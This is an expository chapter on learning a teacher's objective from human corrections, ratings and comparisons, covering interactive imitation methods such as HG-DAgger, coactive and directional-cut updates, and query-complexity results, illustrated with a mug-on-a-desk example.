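### A centimetre can cost nothing or everything

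So far, distance has meant distance between actions, which is a poor measure of how much an error matters. A driver who turns the rim of the steering wheel a centimetre too far can turn it back on an empty road, but may crash beside a parked lorry. In *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation* (Pan, Cheng and Hughes, 2025), a gripper measuring 12 by 20 millimetres has to grasp an artificial raspberry 16 millimetres across, so an error of 10 millimetres makes failure much more likely.

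In the desk example, a learner that mistakes lost points for squared distances can put the mug in the wrong place. Suppose errors towards the front or back are nine times as bad as sideways errors. A mug at (4, 4) then loses 1 point and a mug at (3, 5) loses 9, though both are a centimetre from the best spot. The owner reports losses of 153, 153 and 9 at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 4). Taking these for squared distances, the learner solves 12x = 36 and 8y = 160 and puts the mug at (3, 20), 16 centimetres too far back. It could detect the mistake by checking its answer, since (3, 20) is about 20 centimetres from (0, 0) and the first report implied about 12.

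The same distance can also matter more to one individual than to another. Weisenthal, Eckard and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality-based reward learning with applications to toxicology*, model a mouse's reward for pressing a lever as minus the squared distance from the best behaviour, multiplied by a number θ. A mouse with θ = 1 that is one unit off has the same reward as a mouse with θ = 0.25 that is two units off. The experimenters know the best behaviour and want to find θ for mice exposed to a toxicant and for unexposed mice. They can learn only the relative size of the two values from the behaviour, so they set the scale themselves by requiring the values to add up to 1.

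A teacher who says "you were far off" may mean either that the action was far from the right one or that it lost a lot of value. Simulated teachers can avoid the ambiguity, and those in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* base their ratings on lost value.

### People seldom report distances

Very few studies ask people to report only how far off an action is. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorts the signals people use to teach robots into evaluation, correction, demonstration, information and observation, with no category for distance alone. Designers also favour directions when a machine teaches a person to move. *Design Space of Visual Feedforward And Corrective Feedback* (2024), a review of such systems, counts seven set-ups that showed people the size of their error and 17 that showed them how to correct it.

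The nearest equivalent is a report of how far a robot has got with its task. In *HELP* (2026), annotators mark moments in a video and assign progress values, which can be negative when the robot moves away from its goal. These values describe the situation the robot has reached, not the gap between its action and the best one. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that similar actions can have very different effects on progress, depending on the state and the goal.

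People also find these numbers laborious to give. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, had 12 annotators label 100 robot recordings in several ways. Scoring progress directly took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76 percent of the results without revision. Marking where each subtask ended and where the robot struggled or lost progress took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 90 percent without revision. A program then turned those marks into a progress curve. The result comes from videos of long tasks, but it suggests that a designer who wants distances should calculate them from easier judgements.

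### Naming the action

One exact absolute correction gives the right action without any of this geometry. Schiavi and colleagues train a model of the teacher that predicts both the correction's direction and its distance, so a person doesn't have to supply both. But when a person can take the controls, the usual approach is to let them act and treat their action as the right one.

In DAgger, the teacher may have to label actions while the learner is driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes the labels worse, because people steer by feeling how the car responds. If the car doesn't respond to their steering, or control keeps switching between them and the learner, the controls seem to lag and people may overcorrect.

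In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until the person judges that the car is entering an unsafe state. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The program adds the person's recovery actions to the earlier data and retrains the policy. It stores no labels while the learner is in control.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 of the driver's actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the learner took more control. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and a policy trained only on the driver's demonstrations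 collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few failures, the real-car test is weak evidence for this ranking.

The most demanding kind of feedback is even harder to give when the person has to take over, because they must also notice the problem in time. Metz and colleagues add that recommending a different action means imagining a future that hasn't happened. Kelly and colleagues consider their method unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react. Some later methods help detect problems. ThriftyDAgger, described in *Physical AI* (2026), signals for help when a state looks unfamiliar or the robot seems unlikely to finish the task.

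Others change what happens after the person takes over. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mixes the person's command with the policy's, giving the person more control when the two commands disagree, when the policy is uncertain or when the person pushes hard. After five rounds of corrections by two of the researchers, a robot arm scooped almonds successfully in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 with HG-DAgger, and put a can in a cupboard in 14 of 20, compared with 8 of 20.

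Results in the same study depended heavily on the teacher's skill. When 14 novices gave the corrections instead of the researchers, both methods gained less, and HG-DAgger's success at scooping almonds fell to zero. In a simulated coffee-making task, training on the blended actions worked better than training on the human part alone, with 27 percent success against 23 after three rounds and a wider gap after two. This suggests that the person's action was not always the best one to copy.

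One remedy is to treat the named action as approximately right. For an absolute correction, Li and colleagues accept every action within a ball around the one the teacher named. The ball's radius is a chosen fraction of the distance between the learner's action and the teacher's. If the robot chooses (0, 0), the owner names (3, 4) and the fraction is one half, any spot within 2.5 centimetres of (3, 4) is acceptable. When they added random errors to a simulated teacher's actions, average success on four tasks fell from 97 to 93 percent with the ball and from 78 to 17 percent with HG-DAgger.

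### Corrections that fade

Taking over is also tiring because the person has to keep control for as long as the robot would otherwise go wrong. Pan and colleagues let the person add an offset to the robot's action instead. They call the method decaying relative correction, but the person gives the offset's size as well as its direction, using a handle that moves freely in space. If the offset is v and the person gives it at time t₀, the robot's action at a later time t is

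a′ₜ = aₜ + v(1 − r)^(t − t₀),

where aₜ is the action the policy would have taken and r is the decay rate. With v = (3, 4) and r = 0.2, the offset is 5 centimetres long at first, then 4, then 3.2, and it keeps shrinking until the person gives another.

Keeping the offset for later steps saves effort if errors persist, because a robot that reaches too far left now will probably do so at the next step too. If the error disappears at once, the remaining offset pushes the robot away from the right action. The person can also make the offset too large, and Jin and colleagues suspect that methods relying on the size of a correction work poorly with large corrections near the desired motion.

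With fading corrections, people intervened in about 30 percent fewer steps than when they overrode the robot completely, both on the raspberry task and on wiping a stain from a whiteboard. The average score for picking raspberries rose from 0.15 to nearly 0.9 over three rounds of ten corrected attempts each. Picking a berry without placing it in the box counted as half a success. Pan and colleagues did not train a policy on full overrides for comparison, so their results show that fading corrections take less human effort, but not whether the robot learns as much from each correction.

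## Recovering the teacher's objective from corrections

A learned objective can carry over to a new desk even though a learned spot may not. But several objectives can explain the same behaviour, even when the behaviour is perfect. For example, the two objectives had the same best spot, (3, 4), until a plate covered it.

*Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even many best actions from different situations never identify the expert's objective. In effect, the expert sets two dials, each anywhere from −1 to 1, in one of two situations. The expert always turns the first dial to 1, and turns the second to −1 in one situation and to 1 in the other. An objective that rewards only the first dial fits all these choices, because the expert's setting always ties for best, but a learner with that objective could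 set the second dial anywhere.

A correction gives information about actions other than the best one, because it compares what the learner did with something better. To see how this can reveal an objective, we can multiply out the reward on the desk:

6x + 8y − (x² + y²) − 25.

The −25 doesn't affect which spot is best. Suppose the robot already knows the term −(x² + y²), which keeps the mug near its starting point. It has to learn only two weights, the points the owner gives for each centimetre to the right and each centimetre towards the back. The true weights are w* = (6, 8). A robot that estimates the weights as (w₁, w₂) puts the mug at (w₁/2, w₂/2).

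### Changing the weights by the change in features

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, proposed a method in which the user only has to return something better than what the system offered. If a search engine lists results A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, the program infers that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. It then changes the weights by the difference in features, Φ:

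w ← w + Φ(improved) − Φ(offered).

On the desk, the robot starts with weights of (0, 0) and the mug at (0, 0). The owner slides the mug to (2, 2), a better position but not the best one. Both features, x and y, rise by 2, so the weights become (2, 2) and the robot next puts the mug at (1, 1). The owner slides it to (3, 3), the weights become (4, 4), and the mug goes to (2, 2). If the owner now moves it to (3, 4), the weights become (5, 6) and the mug goes to (2.5, 3).

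Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the quality of a correction by the fraction α of the possible improvement that it achieves. Moving the mug from (0, 0) to (2, 2) raises the reward from −25 to −5, which is 20 of the 25 points available, so α is 0.8. They prove that if every correction achieves at least a fraction α, the average regret, meaning the average value lost by not offering the best object, is at most

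2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

after T rounds, where R is a limit on the length of the feature vectors.

The proof compares how fast the inner product w · w* and the length of w grow. Each update raises w · w* by exactly the value that the user's correction gained, so this product equals the total gain so far. The length of w grows slowly. The learner always offers the object that scores highest under its current weights, so the improved object never scores higher under those weights. Each update is therefore at a right angle to the current weights or points partly against them, and after T rounds w is at most 2R√T long. Since an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, the total gain is at most 2R√T‖w*‖. Dividing by αT gives the bound.

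Corrections that achieve less than α raise the bound by their average shortfall divided by α, so a few bad ones do limited harm. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can beat the 1/√T rate in general. But their proof introduces a new feature in every round, so it doesn't rule out faster learning when there are only a few weights.

One study checked whether people return improvements, using records of 16 students answering questions with Google. The order inferred from a student's clicks was better than the original order for about 60 percent of queries and worse for about 10 percent. In most of the other cases, the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing. The pattern also held for students who had unknowingly received the results in reverse order.

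*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) extends the method and its regret bound to robot arms, using features that describe a whole motion. According to Jin and colleagues, the person either picks the best of several candidate motions or physically shows the robot a preferred one.

A person standing next to a robot may simply push it. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, observe that robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and gone back to what they were doing. They treat it as evidence about the weights instead. A push happens at one moment, while the features depend on the whole motion, so the program spreads the push along the rest of the planned path and takes the resulting path, ξ_H, as the one the person wanted. If ξ_R is the robot's original path, the update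 is

w ← w + η[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)],

where η sets the size of the step. This is nearly the same formula as in coactive learning, although Bajcsy and colleagues reach it by a different route, through a model in which people push imperfectly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the intuition: if the corrected path passes further from an object, the weight on distance to that object goes up.

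*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) applies the update to a robot carrying coffee, which has to trade off the length of its path, the height of the cup above the table and its distance from the person. The robot that updated its weights needed fewer corrections to follow the path the person wanted than a robot that only bent its path in response to each push, but the person put in more effort.

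### Corrections that go too far

These updates rely on the corrected motion being better than the original. If the mug is at (0, 0), the owner can move it anywhere within 5 centimetres of (3, 4). If it is at (3, 3), the new position must be within 1 centimetre of (3, 4). Pushing the mug 3 centimetres straight back is therefore an improvement from (0, 0) but makes things worse from (3, 3). The region of valid corrections shrinks as the robot improves, so the person has to correct it more carefully.

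A small step size limits the damage. On the desk with η = 1, the robot moves the mug half as far as the owner did, so a push of 3 centimetres from (3, 3) leads to (3, 4.5), which is an improvement. But a push of 5 centimetres leads to (3, 5.5), farther from the right spot than before. A smaller η would keep that push from making the placement worse, but it would slow learning everywhere else.

Jin and colleagues showed the problem by teaching a simulated pendulum to swing up, using simulated corrections of three sizes. The feature-difference update learned fastest with the largest corrections (0.00125), but its errors rose sharply after about 30 corrections, when the motion was already close to the desired one. With the smallest corrections (0.0008), it learned stably but slowly.

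With the two larger sizes, the weights also settled on wrong values, even though the motion came to match the desired one. The regret bound allows this because regret measures only how good the behaviour is. The wrong weights did no harm for the pendulum, but they could in a new task, which is where a learned objective is supposed to help.

### Each direction cuts the set of weights

Jin and colleagues' own method ignores the size of a correction. It assumes only that the correction a satisfies

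⟨−∇J(u, w*), a⟩ > 0,

where J is the cost that the person wants to keep low, u is the robot's current sequence of inputs, such as motor torques, and ⟨ , ⟩ denotes the inner product. In other words, a can be any improving direction. Half of all possible directions satisfy this, however close the robot is to the desired motion.

An improving direction rules out almost nothing about the best action, but it tells the learner much more about the weights. When the cost is a weighted sum of known features, its gradient is linear in the weights. The robot also knows its own dynamics and the motion it planned, so it can turn the assumption into an inequality,

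⟨h, w*⟩ + b < 0,

in which it can compute both h and b. The true weights must lie on one side of a hyperplane, and the robot can discard everything on the other side.

In the desk example, the gradient of the reward at the robot's chosen spot is w* − w, the true weights minus the robot's guess. A correction a therefore means that (w* − w) · a > 0, and the boundary is the line through w at right angles to a. The boundary also passes through the current guess in general, because the robot has chosen the motion that is best under its guess, so the gradient calculated with those weights is zero.

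The person chooses the angle of the cut, but the robot chooses the point it passes through. A guess near the edge of the remaining region risks a cut that removes only a sliver, so Jin and colleagues choose a point near the middle:

1. The program starts with a box of weights large enough to contain the true ones.
2. It finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region and takes its centre as the guess.
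3. The robot plans and carries out the best motion under that guess, and the person corrects it.
4. The program computes the cut, discards the wrong side and returns to step 2.

Suppose each weight on the desk can be anywhere from 0 to 20, so the starting region has an area of 400.

| Guess at the weights | Mug position | Distance from (3, 4) | Owner's correction | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
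| (10, 10) | (5, 5) | 2.2 cm | Left | 200 |
| (5, 10) | (2.5, 5) | 1.1 cm | Right and forward | 100 |
| (5, 5) | (2.5, 2.5) | 1.6 cm | Back | 50 |
| (6.7, 8.3) | (3.3, 4.2) | 0.4 cm | – | – |

The third guess is worse than the second, even though the region has halved. A truthful correction always shrinks the region, but the centre of the new region can be farther from the true weights than the old centre was.

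### How many cuts are enough

With r weights to learn, Jin and colleagues state that each cut leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume. If every weight starts between −R and R, the volume is at most (2R)^r at first and at most (1 − 1/r)^k (2R)^r after k cuts. They stop when it falls to (2ε)^r, the volume of a box with sides of 2ε. Taking logarithms gives the largest number of corrections the method can need:

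K = r ln(R/ε) / −ln(1 − 1/r).

The pendulum has four weights, with R = 5 and ε = 0.1. The numerator is 4 × ln 50, or 15.65, and the denominator is −ln 0.75, or 0.288. Their ratio is 54.4, so the limit is 55 corrections. This limit is somewhat loose, because the pendulum's weights start between 0 and 5 rather than between −5 and 5. Starting from the actual volume of 625 would reduce it to 45.

The limit rises quickly with the number of weights. With seven weights, as in the quadrotor game described below, the limit would be 178 for the same R and ε. Cutting through the region's centre of gravity would leave at most about 63 percent of the volume for any number of weights, but that centre is harder to compute.

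The formula does not hold for two weights, where it implies that each cut leaves at most half the area. The cuts in the table happen to leave exactly half, but if the owner had answered "right" at the third guess, which would have been as truthful as "back", 62.5 of the 100 units would have remained. Jin and colleagues' experiments use between four and seven weights.

More generally, the guess can be far from the true weights even when the remaining region has a small volume. Jin and colleagues suggest using ε to indicate this distance, but it is reliable only if the region is about equally wide in every direction. With four weights, the stopping volume is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. A sliver 5 units long and less than 0.07 units across in the other three directions has the same volume, and a guess at its middle could be wrong by 2.5. Such a sliver could remain if the person kept refining one trade-off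 and never commented on another. In the pendulum simulation, however, where corrections came at random moments, the weights converged to the true ones after about 20 corrections, and the motion was right after about 10.

### Seventeen people and two games

Jin and colleagues then compared the directional method with the feature-difference update in two simulated games. People taught a two-jointed arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and a quadrotor to fly through a gate and land. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Each of 17 participants played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which method they were using. A round counted as a failure if the arm had not succeeded after 20 corrections, or the quadrotor after 15.

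| | Directional cuts | Feature-difference update |
|---|---|---|
| Success, robot arm | 97.65% | 80% |
| Success, quadrotor | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round, robot arm | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Corrections per successful round, quadrotor | 3.27 | 12.20 |

The directional method also seemed easier to learn. With the arm, people using it failed no rounds before they began to succeed consistently, while people using the feature-difference update failed 0.82 rounds on average. The difference for the quadrotor was not statistically significant. In a separate test, a newcomer who had practised on the game used three corrections to teach a real quadrotor to fly through a gate.

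The large gap in the number of corrections comes only partly from the kind of feedback. People gave all their corrections on a keyboard, and the program inferred the size from how long they held down a key, up to a maximum. This is awkward, and people might express size better by pushing a real arm. The algorithms also differ, because the cutting method keeps every earlier cut while the feature-difference update takes one small step per correction. In the pendulum simulation, both methods received the same kind of simulated corrections and cutting still needed fewer, so at least part of its advantage comes from the algorithm.

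The participants were volunteers from Purdue University's College of Engineering, 16 of them men, and only five had no background in robotics or a related field. The games measured whether the robot completed the task it was being taught, but not whether the learned objective worked anywhere else.

### One wrong answer can remove the right weights

Cutting is efficient because it never restores what it has discarded, but this also makes mistakes permanent. Suppose the owner sees the mug at (5, 5) and presses "right" by accident. The program keeps the half of the box where w₁ is above 10 and discards the half that contains (6, 8). Even if the owner truthfully answers "left" every time after that, each answer only shrinks the remaining region towards the line w₁ = 10, so the mug approaches a position 5 centimetres to the right but never reaches the correct 3. The feature-difference update would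 recover from the same mistake, because later moves to the left would bring the weight back down.

A person who changes their mind can cause the same problem. Jin and colleagues note that when several motions are good, their method works only if all the corrections aim for the same one.

Their remedy for mistakes is to average several corrections before each cut, so that only the average has to point to the improving side. The person can give these corrections at different moments of one run or over repeated runs of the same motion. Averaging helps with random mistakes but not with bias. Suppose the owner answers only "left" or "right" and is wrong one time in five, independently. If the program makes ten cuts from single answers, all ten will be right only 11 percent of the time. Averaging three answers per cut raises this to 33 percent, and averaging five raises it to 55 percent, but the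 owner then has to answer 50 times.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses comparisons between two motions to cut down the set of candidate objectives. Only a false comparison can remove the true objective from this set, so the method bases its cuts on batches of comparisons.

### When the starting box is too small

The true weights may also lie outside the initial box if the designer made it too small. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to detect this. Its robot uses model predictive control (MPC), replanning a short stretch of motion at every step. The robot is given the task's cost function and uses corrections to learn a safety constraint, such as which positions are too close to a gate.

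Each correction produces two cuts, one from its direction, as before, and one from its timing. Xie and colleagues assume that people step in before the robot becomes unsafe, so the robot's current plan must be safe under the true constraint.

If the starting box does not contain the true weights, the remaining region shrinks towards the edge of the box. Suppose the box for the mug ran only from 0 to 5 for each weight. The owner would keep asking for the mug to go further right or further back, and the guesses would approach the upper limits. After the maximum number of corrections, the program therefore checks whether its guess is very close to the edge and, if so, reports that the box was probably wrong. In a simulated test, the true weights were 0.6 and 1, but the box only went up to 0.8. The guesses moved steadily towards the edge, and the program stopped after seven corrections.

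This check would not detect the accidental "right" in the earlier example, because those guesses settle near w₁ = 10, in the middle of the box. It may also miss an objective that depends on something the features leave out. In that case no weights are correct, inside the box or outside it, and the guesses need not move towards an edge.

Xie and colleagues tested the method with 15 people, 13 of them men. In two simulated games, one with a drone and one with a robot arm, about 89 percent of attempts at each succeeded, after an average of about 16 corrections. On a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, 84 percent succeeded, after about seven. Most failures happened because people gave wrong corrections, even though the method allows for averaging. Xie and colleagues suggest screening out suspicious corrections or loosening each cut slightly, so that a slightly wrong correction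 does not remove the true weights. They had not yet tested either idea.

The drone game also shows that a learned objective can transfer poorly. The drone had to fly through a gate to reach targets that were all higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge. The constraint it learned matched the top edge well but not the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if the target is below the gate. They propose training with more varied targets. Although the method has a convergence proof and users mostly succeeded with it, the drone could learn only about situations in which someone had corrected it.

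### Learning from a series of best actions

A teacher who can show the best action every time gives the learner absolute corrections. Recovering the teacher's objective from these corrections is known as online inverse linear optimisation. In each round, the learner receives a set of available actions, chooses one, and then sees the action that scores highest under the teacher's objective. The objective is a weighted sum with n unknown weights, and regret here means the total value lost over T rounds.

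The available actions change from round to round, so seeing which one is best each time gives the learner information about the teacher's objective. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a method whose regret over T rounds grows no faster than n ln T, where n is the number of weights in the objective. An earlier method reached the same rate by cutting down the region of possible weights, but its list of cuts grew with every round. The new method makes a fixed-size update instead, so the time per round does not grow with the number of examples.

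It can also be adapted for a teacher whose actions aren't always best. If the teacher's choices lose a total value of Δ, the regret relative to those choices is of order n ln T + √(Δ n ln T). Quadrupling Δ only doubles the second term, whereas a single wrong cut can permanently exclude the true weights.

In 2026, two further methods removed the dependence on T, so total regret stays below a constant multiple of n, the number of weights, however long learning continues. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then lowered the bound to a constant multiple of √n for weights and actions that are vectors of length at most 1. No method can improve this bound by more than a constant factor.

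The constant in the proof is 2²¹, or about two million. Since the learner can lose at most 2 in one round, the bound is not useful for the first million rounds. Sakaue also leaves open whether any method can achieve the √n rate in a practical amount of computing time.

The method behind this bound compares the available actions with one another and draws its choice from a probability distribution. It doesn't first settle on an estimate of the weights and choose the best action under it, so it doesn't recover an objective in the usual sense. One of the other 2026 methods, by Cai and colleagues, does keep such an estimate and has regret of order n. Sakaue reports that Cai and colleagues' method also has a guarantee when teachers return any action at least as good as the learner's, as in coactive learning, but this guarantee compares the learner only with the actions those teachers return.

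Fatemi and colleagues limit how often learned weights will fail to predict the expert's choice when new situations arise at random. If n learned weights fit all T examples so far, then with probability at least 1 − β, some other choice will score higher than the expert's in at most a fraction (2/T)(n + ln(1/β)) of new situations. With four weights and 95 percent confidence, 140 examples lower this limit to 10 percent.

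Ties count as successes under this guarantee, so the objective that ignored the second dial would satisfy it perfectly. Much as Jin and colleagues choose the centre of an ellipsoid, Fatemi and colleagues choose weights well inside the consistent set to avoid such ties. They prove that the learner's own action then matches the expert's at the same rate, up to constants.

All these results depend on seeing the best action itself. Sakaue and colleagues point out that if the teacher instead gives a noisy score for the action the learner chose, the worst-case regret of any method grows at least as fast as n√T. Ignoring constants, n√T is 400 for four weights and 10,000 rounds, compared with about 37 for n ln T.

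## What a scalar reward reveals

How much a learner can infer from a rating depends on what it knows about the formula that produced the rating. If it knows the formula, and the reward falls steadily with distance from the best spot, it can convert each rating into a distance. Three ratings then locate that spot, just as three distances did.

Owners don't usually know their own formula. Suppose this one gives c points for a perfect spot and takes off k points for each squared centimetre of error, and the robot knows neither number. If the best spot is (a, b), the rating for a mug at (x, y) is

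r = c − k[(x − a)² + (y − b)²] = m + px + qy − k(x² + y²),

where p = 2ka, q = 2kb and m stands for everything that doesn't change with x or y. The rating is linear in the four unknowns m, p, q and k, so four exact ratings are enough.

Suppose the ratings at (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 0) are 5, 5, 8.2 and 6.8. Subtracting the first from the others gives 6p − 36k = 0, 4q − 16k = 3.2 and 3p − 9k = 1.8. So k = 0.2, p = 1.2 and q = 1.6, and the best spot, (p/(2k), q/(2k)), is (3, 4). If the owner rates everything a point too high, only c changes and the robot still finds (3, 4). A bias in favour of one side of the desk would shift the answer.

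The four probes must not all lie on one line or one circle. This rules out the corners of a rectangle, which always lie on a circle and which a designer might well choose. For example, probes at (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 4) and (6, 4) get ratings of 5, 5, 8.2 and 8.2, and every spot on the line x = 3 more than 2 centimetres back fits those ratings for some value of k.

### When the formula is wrong or missing

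If errors in different directions lower the reward by different amounts, the learner has more unknowns to find. A general quadratic in x and y has six coefficients, so finding them takes six ratings. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) gives the count for d dimensions as (d + 1)(d + 2)/2, which is 28 for a six-jointed arm.

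A learner that assumes too simple a formula may get no warning that its answer is wrong. On the desk where errors towards the front or back are nine times as bad as sideways errors, the rewards at the same four probes are −153, −153, −9 and −144. The four-rating method fits them perfectly with k = 1, c = 256 and a best spot at (3, 20), the same wrong answer that came from treating lost points as squared distances. Checking that answer against the earlier reports exposed the mistake then, but here four unknowns fit four ratings exactly, so only a fifth rating exposes it. At (3, 20), the fitted formula predicts a reward of 256, but the robot gets −2,304.

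Without a formula for the reward, the learner has to search. Suppose it knows only that nearby actions get similar rewards, and that each component of the action can vary over 16 centimetres. If it searches on a square grid, it must try 144 actions in the desk's two dimensions, or 64 million in six dimensions, to be sure that one is within a centimetre of the best action.

| What the learner knows about the reward | Exact ratings needed in d dimensions | On the desk | Six joints |
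|---|---|---|---|
| A known function of distance | d + 1 | 3 | 7 |
| c − k × distance², with c and k unknown | d + 2 | 4 | 8 |
| A quadratic with unknown coefficients | (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 | 6 | 28 |
| Nearby actions get similar rewards | A grid search, to get within 1 cm | 144 | 64 million |

### The slope between two ratings

Most rewards are easier to search than that because they have a slope to follow. A learner can estimate the slope from the ratings of two actions a distance h apart by dividing the difference between the ratings by h. If each rating has independent noise of typical size σ, the difference has noise of √2σ, and the error in the slope is √2σ/h.

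On the original desk, where the reward is minus the squared distance, the sideways slope at (0, 0) is 6 points per centimetre. Suppose each rating is off by about 1 point. Comparing (0, 0) with (0.1, 0) gives a slope of 5.9 on average, but with an error of about 14, so the robot can hardly tell whether moving left or right raises the reward. Comparing (−3, 0) with (3, 0) gives exactly 6 on average, with an error of 0.24. The robot would need 3,600 pairs of ratings a millimetre apart to estimate the slope as precisely as it can from this one pair.

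The wide pair works so well because the reward is quadratic, and the slope of a quadratic between two points equals its slope at their midpoint. When the reward's shape is unknown, widely spaced probes average over local changes in slope, so the learner has to use closely spaced probes, which give noisier slope estimates.

The noise matters less if both ratings share it. An owner in a bad mood may take two points off everything, but subtracting one rating from the other cancels this. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, analyse learners that get two values with the same noise in each round. These learners can place the two probes as close together as they like. After a given number of rounds, their error is only about √d times what it would be with full gradients, so they need about d times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

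### What values, comparisons and gradients cost

The theory of search is usually about minimising a function, but it also applies to maximising a reward, which is the same as minimising the reward's negative. For smooth, concave rewards, the difficulty of the search depends on A = LR²/ε, where L limits how fast the gradient changes, R is the distance from the starting point to the best action, and ε is the shortfall from the best reward that the learner will accept.

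*Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) gives the amount of exact feedback a learner needs as about √A gradients or, at most, about d√A values. The extra factor of d comes from building a gradient from differences, one component at a time. Dorn and colleagues prove that no method using values can do better by more than a constant factor when A is between 32 and d². With 100 dimensions and A = 10,000, ignoring constants, a learner needs 100 gradients or 10,000 values.

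Surprisingly, the values themselves hardly matter. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, show that answers to "which of these two is better?" do the same job for d√A queries, up to logarithmic factors. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. The program uses comparisons to estimate the direction of the gradient.
2. It searches along that direction for the best point.
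3. It searches a plane that passes through the starting point and the new point and runs parallel to the sum of all the directions so far.

The method never uses the gradient's length, which comparisons can't reveal, just as they can't reveal the scale of an objective's weights. Almost all of the comparisons are made in the first step, the only one that needs a number proportional to d. A teacher who pointed in the direction of steepest improvement would make that step unnecessary.

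Noise widens the gap between values and gradients. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) studied rewards that curve downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*. With T noisy gradients, the error falls in proportion to 1/T, but with T noisy values, no method can guarantee better than 1/√T. Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many gradients but a hundred times as many values. They also gave a method that reaches the 1/√T rate using only noisy comparisons, and suggested using it where people already answer "better or worse?", as when an optician fits glasses.

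Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, then showed that the error for smooth rewards of this kind is of order d/√T, which gives the exact dependence on dimension. For quadratics, the error is of order d²/T. This doesn't contradict the earlier limit, which Jamieson and colleagues proved using quadratics, because Shamir's learner can place its probes far apart. In their examples, the range of allowed actions shrinks as the number of ratings grows, so the probes have to be close together.

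Wide probes require the learner to take bad actions on purpose. If every action counts toward the loss, as when the learner places hot coffee on a real desk in each trial, the average loss per round is of order d/√T even for quadratics.

| Feedback | Exact answers needed, smooth concave reward | Error after T noisy answers, strongly curved smooth reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | √A | 1/T |
| Values | d√A | d/√T, or d²/T for quadratics |
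| Comparisons | d√A, times logarithmic factors | d^(3/2)/√T with the 2012 method |

For concave rewards that may have sharp bends, it is still unknown how the smallest achievable loss grows with the dimension d. Rajaraman and Han (2026), in *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, prove that the total loss over n rounds is at least of order d^(4/3)√n when n is large. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the proof under their guidance. In their hard example, ratings give useful information about the target only inside a narrow tube, which the learner must first find. The best known methods lose about d^(3/2)√n, and *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret* (2026) extends this rate to rewards that change from round to round. With 64 dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest achievable loss is between 256√n and 512√n, compared with 64√n for a linear reward.

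### Praise as a judgement of the action

All these results assume that a rating is the reward plus noise. People who train a learner with praise and scolding may mean something else by them, and in a task with many steps, this difference determines what the learner does.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats a person's score as a noisy, slightly delayed estimate of an action's whole value. Knox and colleagues explain that a person watching a robot already has its future in mind, so the score reflects an action's long-term effects as well as its immediate result. TAMER learns to predict the person's score for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't add up future scores, because each score is already supposed to account for long-term effects.

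In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people give scores this way. They compared two models of the learner a teacher expects. A reward-maximising learner tries to collect as much praise as possible over time, while an action-feedback learner treats praise as a signal that its action was correct.

A learner that maximises reward may never finish its task if it can go round in a circle and collect more praise than scolding. In one experiment, people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. A dog that walked along the path, cut back through the garden and started again would collect praise for the steps on the path and scolding for the rest. If the praise outweighed the scolding, a reward-maximising dog would keep circling forever and never enter the house.

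In the first experiment, 39 people scored single steps by 24 different dogs, on a scale from −1 to 1. For 36 of them, the scores for the six steps of the circle had a positive total, and the average total across all 39 was 1.20. Only one person's scores fitted the reward-maximising model. Seventeen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even away from the house, so a dog could have collected praise by walking back and forth.

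In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. They gave less praise as the dog improved, but 24 of them still gave the circle a positive total on the last day. Most people in both experiments thought that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four words of praise, so they hadn't assumed that dogs ignore the future.

### The same step, praised or scolded

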